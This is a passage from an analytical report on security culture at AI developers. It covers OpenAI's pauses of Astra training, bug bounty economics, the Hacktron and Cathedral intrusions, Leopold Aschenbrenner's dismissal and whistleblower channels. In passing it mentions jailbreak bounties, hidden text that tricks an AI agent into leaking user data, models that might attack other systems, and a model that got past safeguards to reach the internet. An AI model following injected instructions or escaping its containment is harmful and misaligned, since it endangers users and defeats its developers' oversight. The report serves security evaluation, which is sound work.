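| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks | After OpenAI had strengthened and tested its research environments |
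| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | As each task moved to a secure environment; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | After the new requirements were in place |

Fortune (2026) reported that the stops delayed Astra's release by weeks, and OpenAI writes of great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that covers severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI imposed the stricter requirements when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, more than three weeks before it announced that Astra had.

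Because the stops followed a public failure, their timing weakens this evidence, as it does for OpenAI's staffing surge. The stops also mainly addressed the risk that a model might attack other systems, not the theft of weights by outsiders, although stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges help against both.

In its two accounts, OpenAI describes the decisions as the company's own and names no person or committee, so it is unclear who used the authority. The CISO may have ordered the pause, the president or chief executive may have decided it, or the framework may have left them little choice. If the CISO could stop Astra work over the objections of research leaders, the same power might prevent the next incident. If senior executives chose to stop, the pause shows what they were willing to do in August 2026, after a public failure, and they could choose differently under the next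 deadline.

One rule from the same period specifies who should act. OpenAI's monitoring system sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop work, who normally bear it, to those who want to continue, which makes it easier for a junior engineer on a night shift to act. The rule does not specify what happens when the research team is sure that the alarm is false and the security team is not. A log of these alerts, with the time of each pause and the name of whoever ended it, would show whether staff follow the rule.

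In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The origin of this decision is public, since the Times reports that the company acted on security concerns its researchers had raised. This is better evidence than the August pause that objections can succeed at OpenAI, because staff raised the problem before the model reached the public. But OpenAI had been embarrassed again just days earlier, when it disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet and that a review had found earlier unauthorized access nobody had noticed at the time.

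Those failures came after the restart of 28 August. They may have involved systems that OpenAI added later, so they do not prove that it resumed work too soon. Still, they give a reviewer reason to ask who approved the restart and what tests the new environments had to pass. A security chief who can stop a training run but has no say in when it resumes may only be able to delay a risk.

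## Bug bounty programs

A developer's bug bounty program is one of the easier indicators for outsiders to check, because they can read its rules and the people who find flaws often describe how the company treated them. Outsiders rarely learn, for example, who approved the restart of a training run. It is less clear what a bounty program indicates about security culture.

### From report to payment

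A program's scope lists the systems outsiders may test and the flaws the company will pay for. Most companies also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise in the May 2026 policy for its program on HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for many companies, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.

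When a report arrives, staff triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it, and how much harm it could do. Under a version of its rules from before March 2025, OpenAI starts with the standard severity ratings of Bugcrowd, the platform it uses, and can change a rating at its sole discretion. Severity largely determines the reward. Engineers then fix the flaw, and the finder waits for permission to publish, which OpenAI's rules say it aims to give within 90 days of the report.

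A good report can get lost in triage. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, told OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him other people's private data. According to his own account, *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), the company mishandled the report, then reopened it, gave it the top priority rating and paid him $2,000. He blames part of the trouble on how closely leaked data can resemble something the model made up, a difficulty peculiar to AI products.

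### Jailbreak rewards and hired attackers

Developers also offer bounties that have little to do with the theft of model weights, so a developer could spend generously on them and still protect its weights poorly. Anthropic runs a separate program for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer any request that its safeguards should block. OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000, which is more than the base reward for most critical flaws in ChatGPT itself. In March 2026, it added a "Safety Bug Bounty" for problems such as hidden text that tricks an AI agent into leaking a user's data (OpenAI, 2026). This program pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

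In a penetration test, a company hires a team to attack agreed systems for an agreed time, and pays whether or not the team gets in. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such tests and bounties as separate practices. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. A company can let a hired team try things that bounty rules forbid, such as deceiving staff or starting from an employee's login. It also knows where the team looked and for how long, so it can learn more from a failed attack than from a lack of bounty reports.

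### What an unclaimed reward means

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed that a market for flaws, such as a bug bounty, could measure what it costs to break a system. Suppose a company offers $50,000 for any new flaw that opens its code repository. If finding one costs a skilled person $10,000 in time and tools, somebody should soon claim the money. A claimed bounty sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking in. If capable people look and nobody claims it, finding a flaw probably costs more than $50,000, so the bounty is a rough lower limit.

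By this argument, a developer that can afford a high standing offer gives a costly signal of good security, because a careless rival would have to pay out repeatedly. Google raised its own rewards fivefold in 2024 on related grounds. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*, Google argued that flaws in more secure products take more effort to find, so rewards should rise too.

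An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security if few people looked for flaws. Suppose a serious flaw exists and each competent searcher has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The reward would stay unclaimed 82% of the time with ten searchers, but less than 2% of the time with 200. Sign-ups are a poor guide to the number of competent searchers. More than 4,500 people had joined OpenAI's program by mid-June 2023, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, but Bugcrowd's founder called the early response "noisy" and said that many newcomers weren't yet finding critical problems.

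A low reward also limits what can be inferred when nobody claims it. An unclaimed $6,500 reward suggests that breaking in costs more than $6,500, but it may still cost only $10,000, which an intelligence service can easily afford. This minimum cost applies only to the systems and methods the program allows, and attackers don't follow those restrictions. Someone who can sell a flaw to a government for $1m also has no financial reason to report it for $100,000, so a reward can go unclaimed even when a flaw has been found.

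### What bounties find, and how returns change

Bug bounty programs find real security flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs and found that outside researchers accounted for roughly a quarter of the security flaws fixed in each browser. Each program cost about as much as one full-time security engineer.

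Returns usually fall as a program ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) examined 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in a given program. Later flaws are harder to find, and rewards don't rise enough to compensate, so researchers move on to newly launched programs. A company that wants more flaws found therefore needs new researchers more than extra effort from existing ones.

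OpenAI's program followed this pattern at first and then departed from it. It had rewarded 14 flaws, at an average of $1,287.50, when Fortune (2023) reported on the launch in April 2023. The Record put the total at 50 two months later, with an average of about $786, and eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) put it at 209 by March 2025. The pace fell from about 25 a month in the first two months to between seven and eight a month over the next 21. Over the following year it rose to about 17 a month, bringing the total to 417 by Quinn's count. OpenAI had raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 at the start of that year, but it had also released many new products, and AI tools had made searching easier. A reviewer can't separate these causes using the totals alone, and could easily be wrong to treat the higher count as a sign of worsening security.

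Higher rewards alone may have only a modest effect on the number of valid reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, estimated from HackerOne data that a 1% higher reward brings 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. At that rate, quadrupling rewards would bring about 15% to 32% more.

### AI-written reports

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports turned out to be genuine. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

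The AI developers have kept their programs open and shifted more of the work onto the finder. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every flaw and may close unvalidated reports written by AI. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for high-quality reports with a reliable demonstration. These rules are sensible, but a reviewer should interpret response times from this period carefully, because a slow answer could reflect either indifference or a backlog of invented flaws.

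AI also helps skilled attackers. The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026 failed with one version of Anthropic's Claude and succeeded with the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. If an attack that fails can succeed weeks later with a new model, a reward that went unclaimed last year is weak evidence of what it costs to break in today.

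### How the two main programs compare

The table compares OpenAI's security bounty with Anthropic's. OpenAI's exclusions come from the rules it published before March 2025, and its response target comes from a disclosure policy (OpenAI, 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products and infrastructure | Infrastructure and code |
| Notable exclusions | Jailbreaks and other problems with model answers | Jailbreaks, deceiving staff, physical break-ins, compromises involving an insider |
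| Top payment | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Not given in the May 2026 policy |
| First response | Aims for 3 business days | 3 business days |
| Deadline for a fix | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Newly released features | Bonus during special campaigns | Previews and betas count as non-core for a month |

OpenAI and Anthropic have identical response times, but these cover only an acknowledgement, which a company can automate. Their treatment of new features is more revealing, because an extra searcher is most likely to find flaws in new code. OpenAI will pay more to have people look there, while Anthropic ranks such flaws below those in its core products, presumably with lower rewards. Anthropic may reasonably prefer to fix the obvious faults in a beta before it pays outsiders to report them.

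OpenAI's payment terms date from 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now has a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses then multiply the base. Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, and the published total implies another 1.15 for a finder in the top tier of the loyalty scheme:

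$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three multipliers applied. Few finders will qualify for all three. Assuming that newcomers earn no loyalty bonus, someone who sends a first, well-documented report about an old feature would get at most $34,500, still more than five times the old amount. The base reward for the most severe flaws has not changed since March 2025, so the headline figure of $172,000 comes from applying new bonuses to the old maximum.

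The loyalty bonus is an odd choice if Maillart and colleagues are right, because it gives the largest premium to people who have probably already found most of the bugs they will find. It may still be worthwhile if it keeps the best of them from leaving for a rival's program.

### What OpenAI had paid shortly before

Hacktron's researchers got from OpenAI's public discussion forum to employees' accounts and the internal code repository in less than three days and spent under $3,000 on AI use. At an illustrative rate of $1,500 a day for each researcher, the whole operation would have cost less than $17,000. By Schechter's reasoning, that total is an upper limit on the price of reaching OpenAI's source code in July 2026.

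OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. An attacker would have used both the forum and the flaw in OpenAI's login system. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) explains that the payment covered only the login flaw because the forum, which runs on another company's software, was outside the bounty's scope.

OpenAI's first reaction was hostile. Its CISO, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to DT Next, which cited messages seen by the New York Times. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said they felt OpenAI was angry at them. Stuckey later apologized, and a spokesperson thanked the researchers and said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised.

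Stuckey had some grounds for complaint. OpenAI's earlier rules told researchers to test only systems within the scope and to use only their own accounts, and Hacktron broke both rules. A company that waives such rules whenever the result is impressive encourages outsiders to access its staff's accounts. But a researcher who followed the rules would have stopped at the forum, and OpenAI might not have learned that an attacker could get from there to its code.

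The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, had a different experience in September when it reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report stalled in the official program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for its severity. An attacker needs some control of the victim's device to exploit the flaw, which may partly explain the amount but not the delay. Most people who report flaws have no friends at OpenAI and would presumably have waited longer.

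The November increase looks like a response to such complaints, although OpenAI presents it as encouragement for independent researchers. Three people had reached OpenAI's code with so few resources a few months earlier that it is difficult to apply Google's explanation for raising rewards, which is that flaws have become harder to find. OpenAI also promised to top up rewards from the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron had been paid by mid-September, too early to qualify.

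### Cathedral and Anthropic

Anthropic also had a dispute in October 2026 with Cathedral, a company that sells AI-driven cybersecurity. Early that month, Cathedral had reported to Anthropic that it had broken in. Its staff had spent several days attacking Anthropic's software directly, without success. They then set AI agents to work on the ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

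The two sides agree on much of what Cathedral reached. Inc. Russia, summarizing the Washington Post's story, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Cathedral stresses how quickly its agents got in, while Anthropic stresses its detection. In a statement carried by TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it "shut off their access the same day". It is unclear whether this means the day of the alert or the day of the report, though the logs would show which. If Anthropic cut off access on the day of the alert, its monitoring worked, though too late to protect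 the transcripts, but if it waited for the report, somebody saw an alert and did not act on it. Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it says it has no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree most sharply about the program's rules. The program requires finders to disclose everything they do inside the systems, and Anthropic says Cathedral did not. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. The May 2026 policy gives Anthropic a basis for its complaint, since finders must report any data they access and may not read communications stored on Anthropic's systems unless they come across them by accident. But Anthropic itself decides whether a finder complied, and no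 independent party has published a comparison of Cathedral's report with the access logs.

Both companies have a financial interest in how the findings are received. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing. Cathedral has investors who value it at $1.4bn and contracts with three federal agencies, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) remarks that an alarming report is its best advertisement. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He considered them serious and said Anthropic could have done much better, but noted that connecting outside software is a huge problem for every company.

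The bounty gave people little reason to look at the suppliers' software. Under the May policy, a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination earns $100, at Anthropic's discretion. With a reward that small, a lack of claims is no evidence that the software was secure. In response to the affair, OpenAI hired Cathedral in November to test its defences, TechRadar reports.

### Reading a program from outside

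Having a bug bounty program barely distinguishes one large developer from another, and the top payment depends mostly on how rich the company is. Time to fix is better evidence, because a fast fix requires people who can find the right engineers and persuade them to drop other work. It should be measured from the first report to a working fix, and should include reports from people unknown to the company. OpenAI took 14 hours to fix the problem Hacktron reported, which shows how fast it can act in an emergency, but Wardle's report shows that the ordinary route can be much slower. A reviewer should ask for the slowest cases as well as the average, and check whether the company improved its figures by downgrading difficult reports.

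The tone a company takes with finders is directly relevant to its security culture, because finders bring unwelcome news that somebody has to deal with. Stuckey's first message is informative because he did not write it for the public, but it is one remark by one person on a bad day, followed by an apology. Several finders independently describing the same hostility or courtesy would be much stronger evidence.

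A bug bounty program's scope may be its most useful feature as an indicator, because anyone can read it. A developer that pays outsiders to test its login systems, employee tools and connections to suppliers is willing to hear about weaknesses in the places where intruders actually get in. Both the developer and the reviewer learn less from a program that pays only for flaws in public products.

Even a broad and generous bounty program provides little evidence of how well a developer protects its model weights. Anthropic excludes insiders, deception of staff and physical intrusion, which are among the likeliest routes for a serious thief. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell researchers to avoid confidential data, so a researcher who follows the rules stops long before testing whether copying a model triggers an alarm. OpenAI's earlier rules mention weights only in passing, saying that the company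 might in rare cases reward academic research on them.

No intruder reached the models themselves in the recent intrusions, but neither Hacktron nor Cathedral claims to have tried to take the weights. Hacktron says it stopped as soon as it had access to the code, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae is therefore too generous in treating the intrusions as evidence that the models sit behind vault-like security.

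## The 2024 dismissal of an OpenAI researcher after a security memo

Employees who report security flaws risk more than outsiders do, because they can lose their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, a project to keep control of AI systems smarter than people, and the company dismissed him in April 2024. Both sides accept those facts. Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed for reporting a security problem, and OpenAI denies that this was the reason. Much of the rest of the account depends on his word or on anonymous sources.

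### The intrusion and the memo

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, relies on two anonymous sources, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. OpenAI acknowledges the intrusion and, according to NDTV, told Reuters that the hacker accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company.

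The same two people said that executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A company that does not call in investigators cannot easily judge whom a hacker works for. For more than a year, a reviewer relying on public records would have found no sign of the intrusion.

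Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023. Three people told Reuters that its title was "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which presumably meant that China could take whatever OpenAI discovered. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom called it helpful.

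The order of events is disputed. Aschenbrenner says a major security incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo and prompted him to send it to a couple of board members. The Times and Reuters take this to be the messaging hack, but OpenAI says it had dealt with that hack and told the board about it before he joined. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. Aschenbrenner may have been referring to a second incident that never became public, or one side may have the dates wrong. A reviewer should therefore not assume that he predicted the hack.

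### The warning and the dismissal

According to Aschenbrenner, board members pressed OpenAI's leaders about security after reading the memo, and within days the leaders made clear they were unhappy with him. He says human resources gave him a formal warning for sending the memo to the board, and that someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage. He is the only source for the details of the warning. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic.

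OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked internal information. He says the alleged leak was a different document, containing ideas about safety and security measures, that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He says such sharing was normal at the time and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending the document. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people, by 2027–2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI had already published a similar four-year timetable.

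Before the dismissal, he says, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty and his conduct in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company searched his digital files and accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document. He says the company told him "this is a firing and not a warning" because he had already been warned over the memo.

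In July 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security. In October 2026, after dismissing three other researchers, the company wrote that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

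Both sides have an interest in being believed. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth close to $1m because he did not want to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. This suggests he valued being free to speak, but it does not make his memory of a conversation more accurate. He also gained from the attention. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that two months after his dismissal, he published a widely read essay on AI and launched an investment fund.

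### From one dismissal to a poor security culture

Someone who treats the case as evidence that OpenAI had a poor security culture relies on four premises:

1. Aschenbrenner complained about security, and the company knew it when it dismissed him.
2. It dismissed him at least partly because of the complaint.
3. It would have treated other people who made similar complaints in much the same way.
4. A company that punishes such complaints usually puts other priorities ahead of security.

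OpenAI's own statement largely supports the first premise. The third is weak. The employees who told Reuters about years of internal security complaints thought managers cared more about competitors, but the Reuters report does not mention any reprisals against them. The fourth is plausible but not certain, because an executive may care about security and still resent an employee who goes over their head.

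Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi sets out the case for retaliation, which is that OpenAI searched Aschenbrenner's files for a reason to dismiss him and found only a harmless document. The post, which predates OpenAI's denial, warns that this is one side of the story.

If the company's explanation is correct, the dismissal may be a good sign. A developer that wants to protect its secrets has to enforce its rules on confidential information, including against people who criticize its security. But if OpenAI usually tolerated this kind of sharing and punished only a critic for it, the dismissal did little to protect its secrets.

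Goldman reports another possible motive for the dismissal. A current OpenAI researcher said Aschenbrenner was willing to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming", although a former colleague praised his readiness to take on neglected work. Goldman also reports an allegation that Aschenbrenner told another company's chief executive how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men deny this, and Goldman says the allegation had nothing to do with the dismissal, so it does not support OpenAI's explanation.

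### Why motives mix and timing misleads

Disputes like this often involve several motives. A persistent complainer may annoy managers and also circulate documents more widely than the rules allow. Annoyed managers may then look more closely at that person's conduct and find breaches they would have missed or forgiven in someone else. Several people usually take part in a dismissal, and they may have different reasons for it.

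By Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI gave him a warning for the memo and would have given him only a warning for the leak if it had been his first offence. He says the company fired him because it counted the leak as a second offence. This would be ordinary escalating discipline if the first warning was fair. But if OpenAI gave him that warning merely for informing the board, the dismissal was partly a punishment for raising a security concern, even if the leak was real.

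This might also reconcile the two sides' statements. OpenAI could believe it disciplined him for how he raised his concerns, and so say sincerely that the concerns themselves did not lead to his departure. Colleagues who heard his version might still conclude that it was dangerous to take a security problem to the board.

Timing is weak evidence of retaliation because some employees who raise concerns would have lost their jobs anyway. Suppose 100 employees raise security concerns in a year, and 4% of staff lose their jobs each year for unrelated reasons. Four of the 100 would be expected to lose their jobs within a year of raising a concern, by coincidence. A developer that encourages employees to raise concerns would have more such coincidences.

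The timing of Aschenbrenner's dismissal fits several explanations. It came months after the memo reached the board, but also about a month after Altman regained his board seat. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, according to The Information, and he was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter supporting Altman's return. His first equity was also about to vest. He says OpenAI had promoted him a few months earlier. If the promotion came after the warning, it counts against the idea that leaders had wanted him gone ever since the memo.

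The earlier calculation with invented figures can be extended to show how much this uncertainty matters. It assumed that credible evidence of punishment for reporting a security problem appears at 5% of adequately secure developers and 25% of the others, so finding such evidence lowered the probability of adequate security from 30% to 8%. Suppose that another 10% of each group dismiss a critic for a genuine breach, and that a reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of dismissal apart. The reviewer then sees a disputed dismissal at 15% of adequately secure developers and 35% of the others, which lowers the probability only to about 16%. If adequately secure developers have more critics, and 20% of them rather than 10% dismiss one for a genuine breach, the probability falls only to 23%.

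### Records that could settle the dispute

Someone with access to OpenAI's files could learn much more. The table shows what each record might contain if one side's account is right.

| Record | In favour of Aschenbrenner's account | In favour of OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The warning letter | Criticizes him for going to the board | Criticizes his wording or conduct, and accepts his right to go to the board |
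| The start of the investigation | Investigators began with him and looked for an offence | They began with a known leak and looked for its source |
| The document he sent out | Contains only public or harmless material | Contains technical or commercial secrets |
| Penalties for comparable leaks | Others kept their jobs | Others lost their jobs, including people who had never complained |
| Work done in response to the memo | Nobody checked its claims | Security staff checked them and fixed confirmed weaknesses |

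The warning letter may be the most useful record because Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal depends on it. If the memo had cast suspicion on colleagues because of their nationality, the company would have had a legitimate reason to object, but there is no published claim that the memo did so. Concern about Chinese espionage was not unreasonable in itself. Federal agents arrested a Google employee in March 2024, a month before OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, on charges of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

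Little public information is available on comparable leaks. In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had spent time on the same safety team, for alleged leaking. The Information mentions no security complaint by him, which slightly favours the view that OpenAI dismissed people for leaking rather than for raising security concerns. But it was unclear what either man had leaked, so the cases may not be comparable.

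The three researchers that OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had also worked on safety. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI accused them of breaking clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing any confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A reviewer would need to know how many other employees had committed similar breaches. OpenAI may have just enforced its rules if the five people it dismissed in 2024 and 2026 were the only ones caught, but the reviewer would have good reason to ask why it singled them out if 50 others had done the same and kept their jobs.

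Companies also have a reason to leave such records unclear. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the explicit reason Aschenbrenner says he received made OpenAI look worse. A company that learns from this may explain less to the next person it dismisses. A vague explanation is poor evidence of retaliation, because a company with a genuine case may also have legal reasons to say little.

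### The person and the warning

Even a complete account of why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner would not show whether it fixed the problems he described. A company can quietly fix every weakness an employee reported while still punishing them, or it can praise them and do nothing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* says that executives ignored two employees' warning about weak monitoring, but it mentions no punishment of either employee.

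How the company handled the warning bears more directly on security than how it treated the person who gave it, because a thief can exploit an unfixed weakness even if that person was treated well. The treatment of the person matters mainly because colleagues may decide not to report the next weakness.

According to Aschenbrenner, the memo led board members to question executives about security. It is much harder to tell what changed as a result. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not hold model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict access controls. One of the five agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. Neither OpenAI nor this source links the restrictions to the memo, so they may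 have been a response to later events.

### How far a 2024 case describes OpenAI in 2026

A reviewer should give this case less weight as OpenAI changes. Dane Stuckey became CISO in October 2024, six months after the dismissal. OpenAI reviews its internal tools and now also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and other ways an attacker could get in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The company has also grown many times over. If it has five times as many staff as it had in 2024, at most a fifth of them could have worked there at the time of the dismissal.

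New staff and better tools matter less if the same few people still decide how to respond to criticism. Altman was chief executive in 2024 and still is, so the case may be better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders respond to unwelcome news than of its current defences. More recent cases would be better evidence of both. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's files should check what happened to the last few employees who took a security concern to someone above Stuckey, and whether anyone fixed the problems they raised.

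## Reporting channels, ignored warnings and silence

Retaliation of the kind Aschenbrenner alleges produces evidence, such as a warning letter or a dismissal, but a warning that managers ignore leaves almost none outside the company.

A speak-up channel may be a telephone hotline, a named officer or a board member, and staff can sometimes use it anonymously. Retaliation includes punishments milder than dismissal, such as a poor performance review. A company can run its channel well and never retaliate against anyone, yet still ignore what its staff report. This happens easily when the person who receives a report has no authority to order a fix, and the person with that authority would have to delay a launch to do so.

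### Why a count of reports misleads

A high number of reports to a speak-up channel can be a good sign or a bad one. The best-known evidence comes from Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Staff answered a survey about their managers and working relationships, while medical investigators spent six months looking for errors. Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer mistakes, but the units with better ratings for leadership and teamwork had more recorded errors.

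She reasoned that nurses in these units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, so the investigators learned of more. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and interviewed staff. He found that the units differed greatly in how openly people could talk about errors, and the more open units generally had higher counts.

With only eight units, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the better-led units may have made fewer mistakes than the others or just as many. The study is good evidence that openness can raise the error count, but it does not establish that a high count is a good sign.

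An invented example shows how this could work at AI developers. Staff at one developer notice 40 security weaknesses in a year and report 75% of them, or 30. Staff at a second notice 100 and report 20%, or 20. The first developer has more reports but fewer weaknesses. If the second then persuades its staff to report half of what they notice, its count rises from 20 to 50 although its defences are no worse.

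Two clearer measures are response time and the share of reports that lead to a change. Response time should run from the report to a decision by someone who can order a repair. A company will rightly reject some reports, so a reviewer should read a few of the rejected ones to check that the rejections were justified. If nearly 100% of reports lead to a change, staff may be raising only easy problems.

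The third measure is what later happened to the people who reported, compared with similar colleagues who did not. Detecting retaliation this way takes many cases. If 40 people report concerns and 10% of comparable staff leave each year, four departures would be normal. Eight or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so even a doubling is only moderate evidence. The comparison also omits people who reported anonymously, as the most frightened are likely to do.

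### What developers promise their staff

All three measures depend on internal records, so outsiders usually start with a company's published commitments. OpenAI's history shows why those commitments matter. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lasting non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the agreement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the agreement was mutual. Silence from people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to criticize.

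OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only company it rated that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publication lets outsiders check the terms, but the company still investigates complaints against itself and decides whether a manager retaliated.

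In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clauses existed.

These promises had two gaps for someone with a security complaint. First, the policy provided for taking reports about the officer's own conduct to the board, but the officer decided what the directors heard about other reports, through regular updates on substantial cases. Second, the channel was for breaches of the policy, and many security weaknesses don't breach any published commitment. The second gap may have widened in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the section on its ASL-3 Security Standard, because an engineer who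 finds a missing safeguard now has fewer specific commitments to cite.

### Whether the law covers an ordinary security complaint

Whistleblower laws have a similar gap. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

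The California Legislature has since passed a law specifically for AI developers, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law prohibits developers from using rules or contracts to silence "covered employees" on certain subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents.

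In California, a developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. The developer must also send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal costs, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

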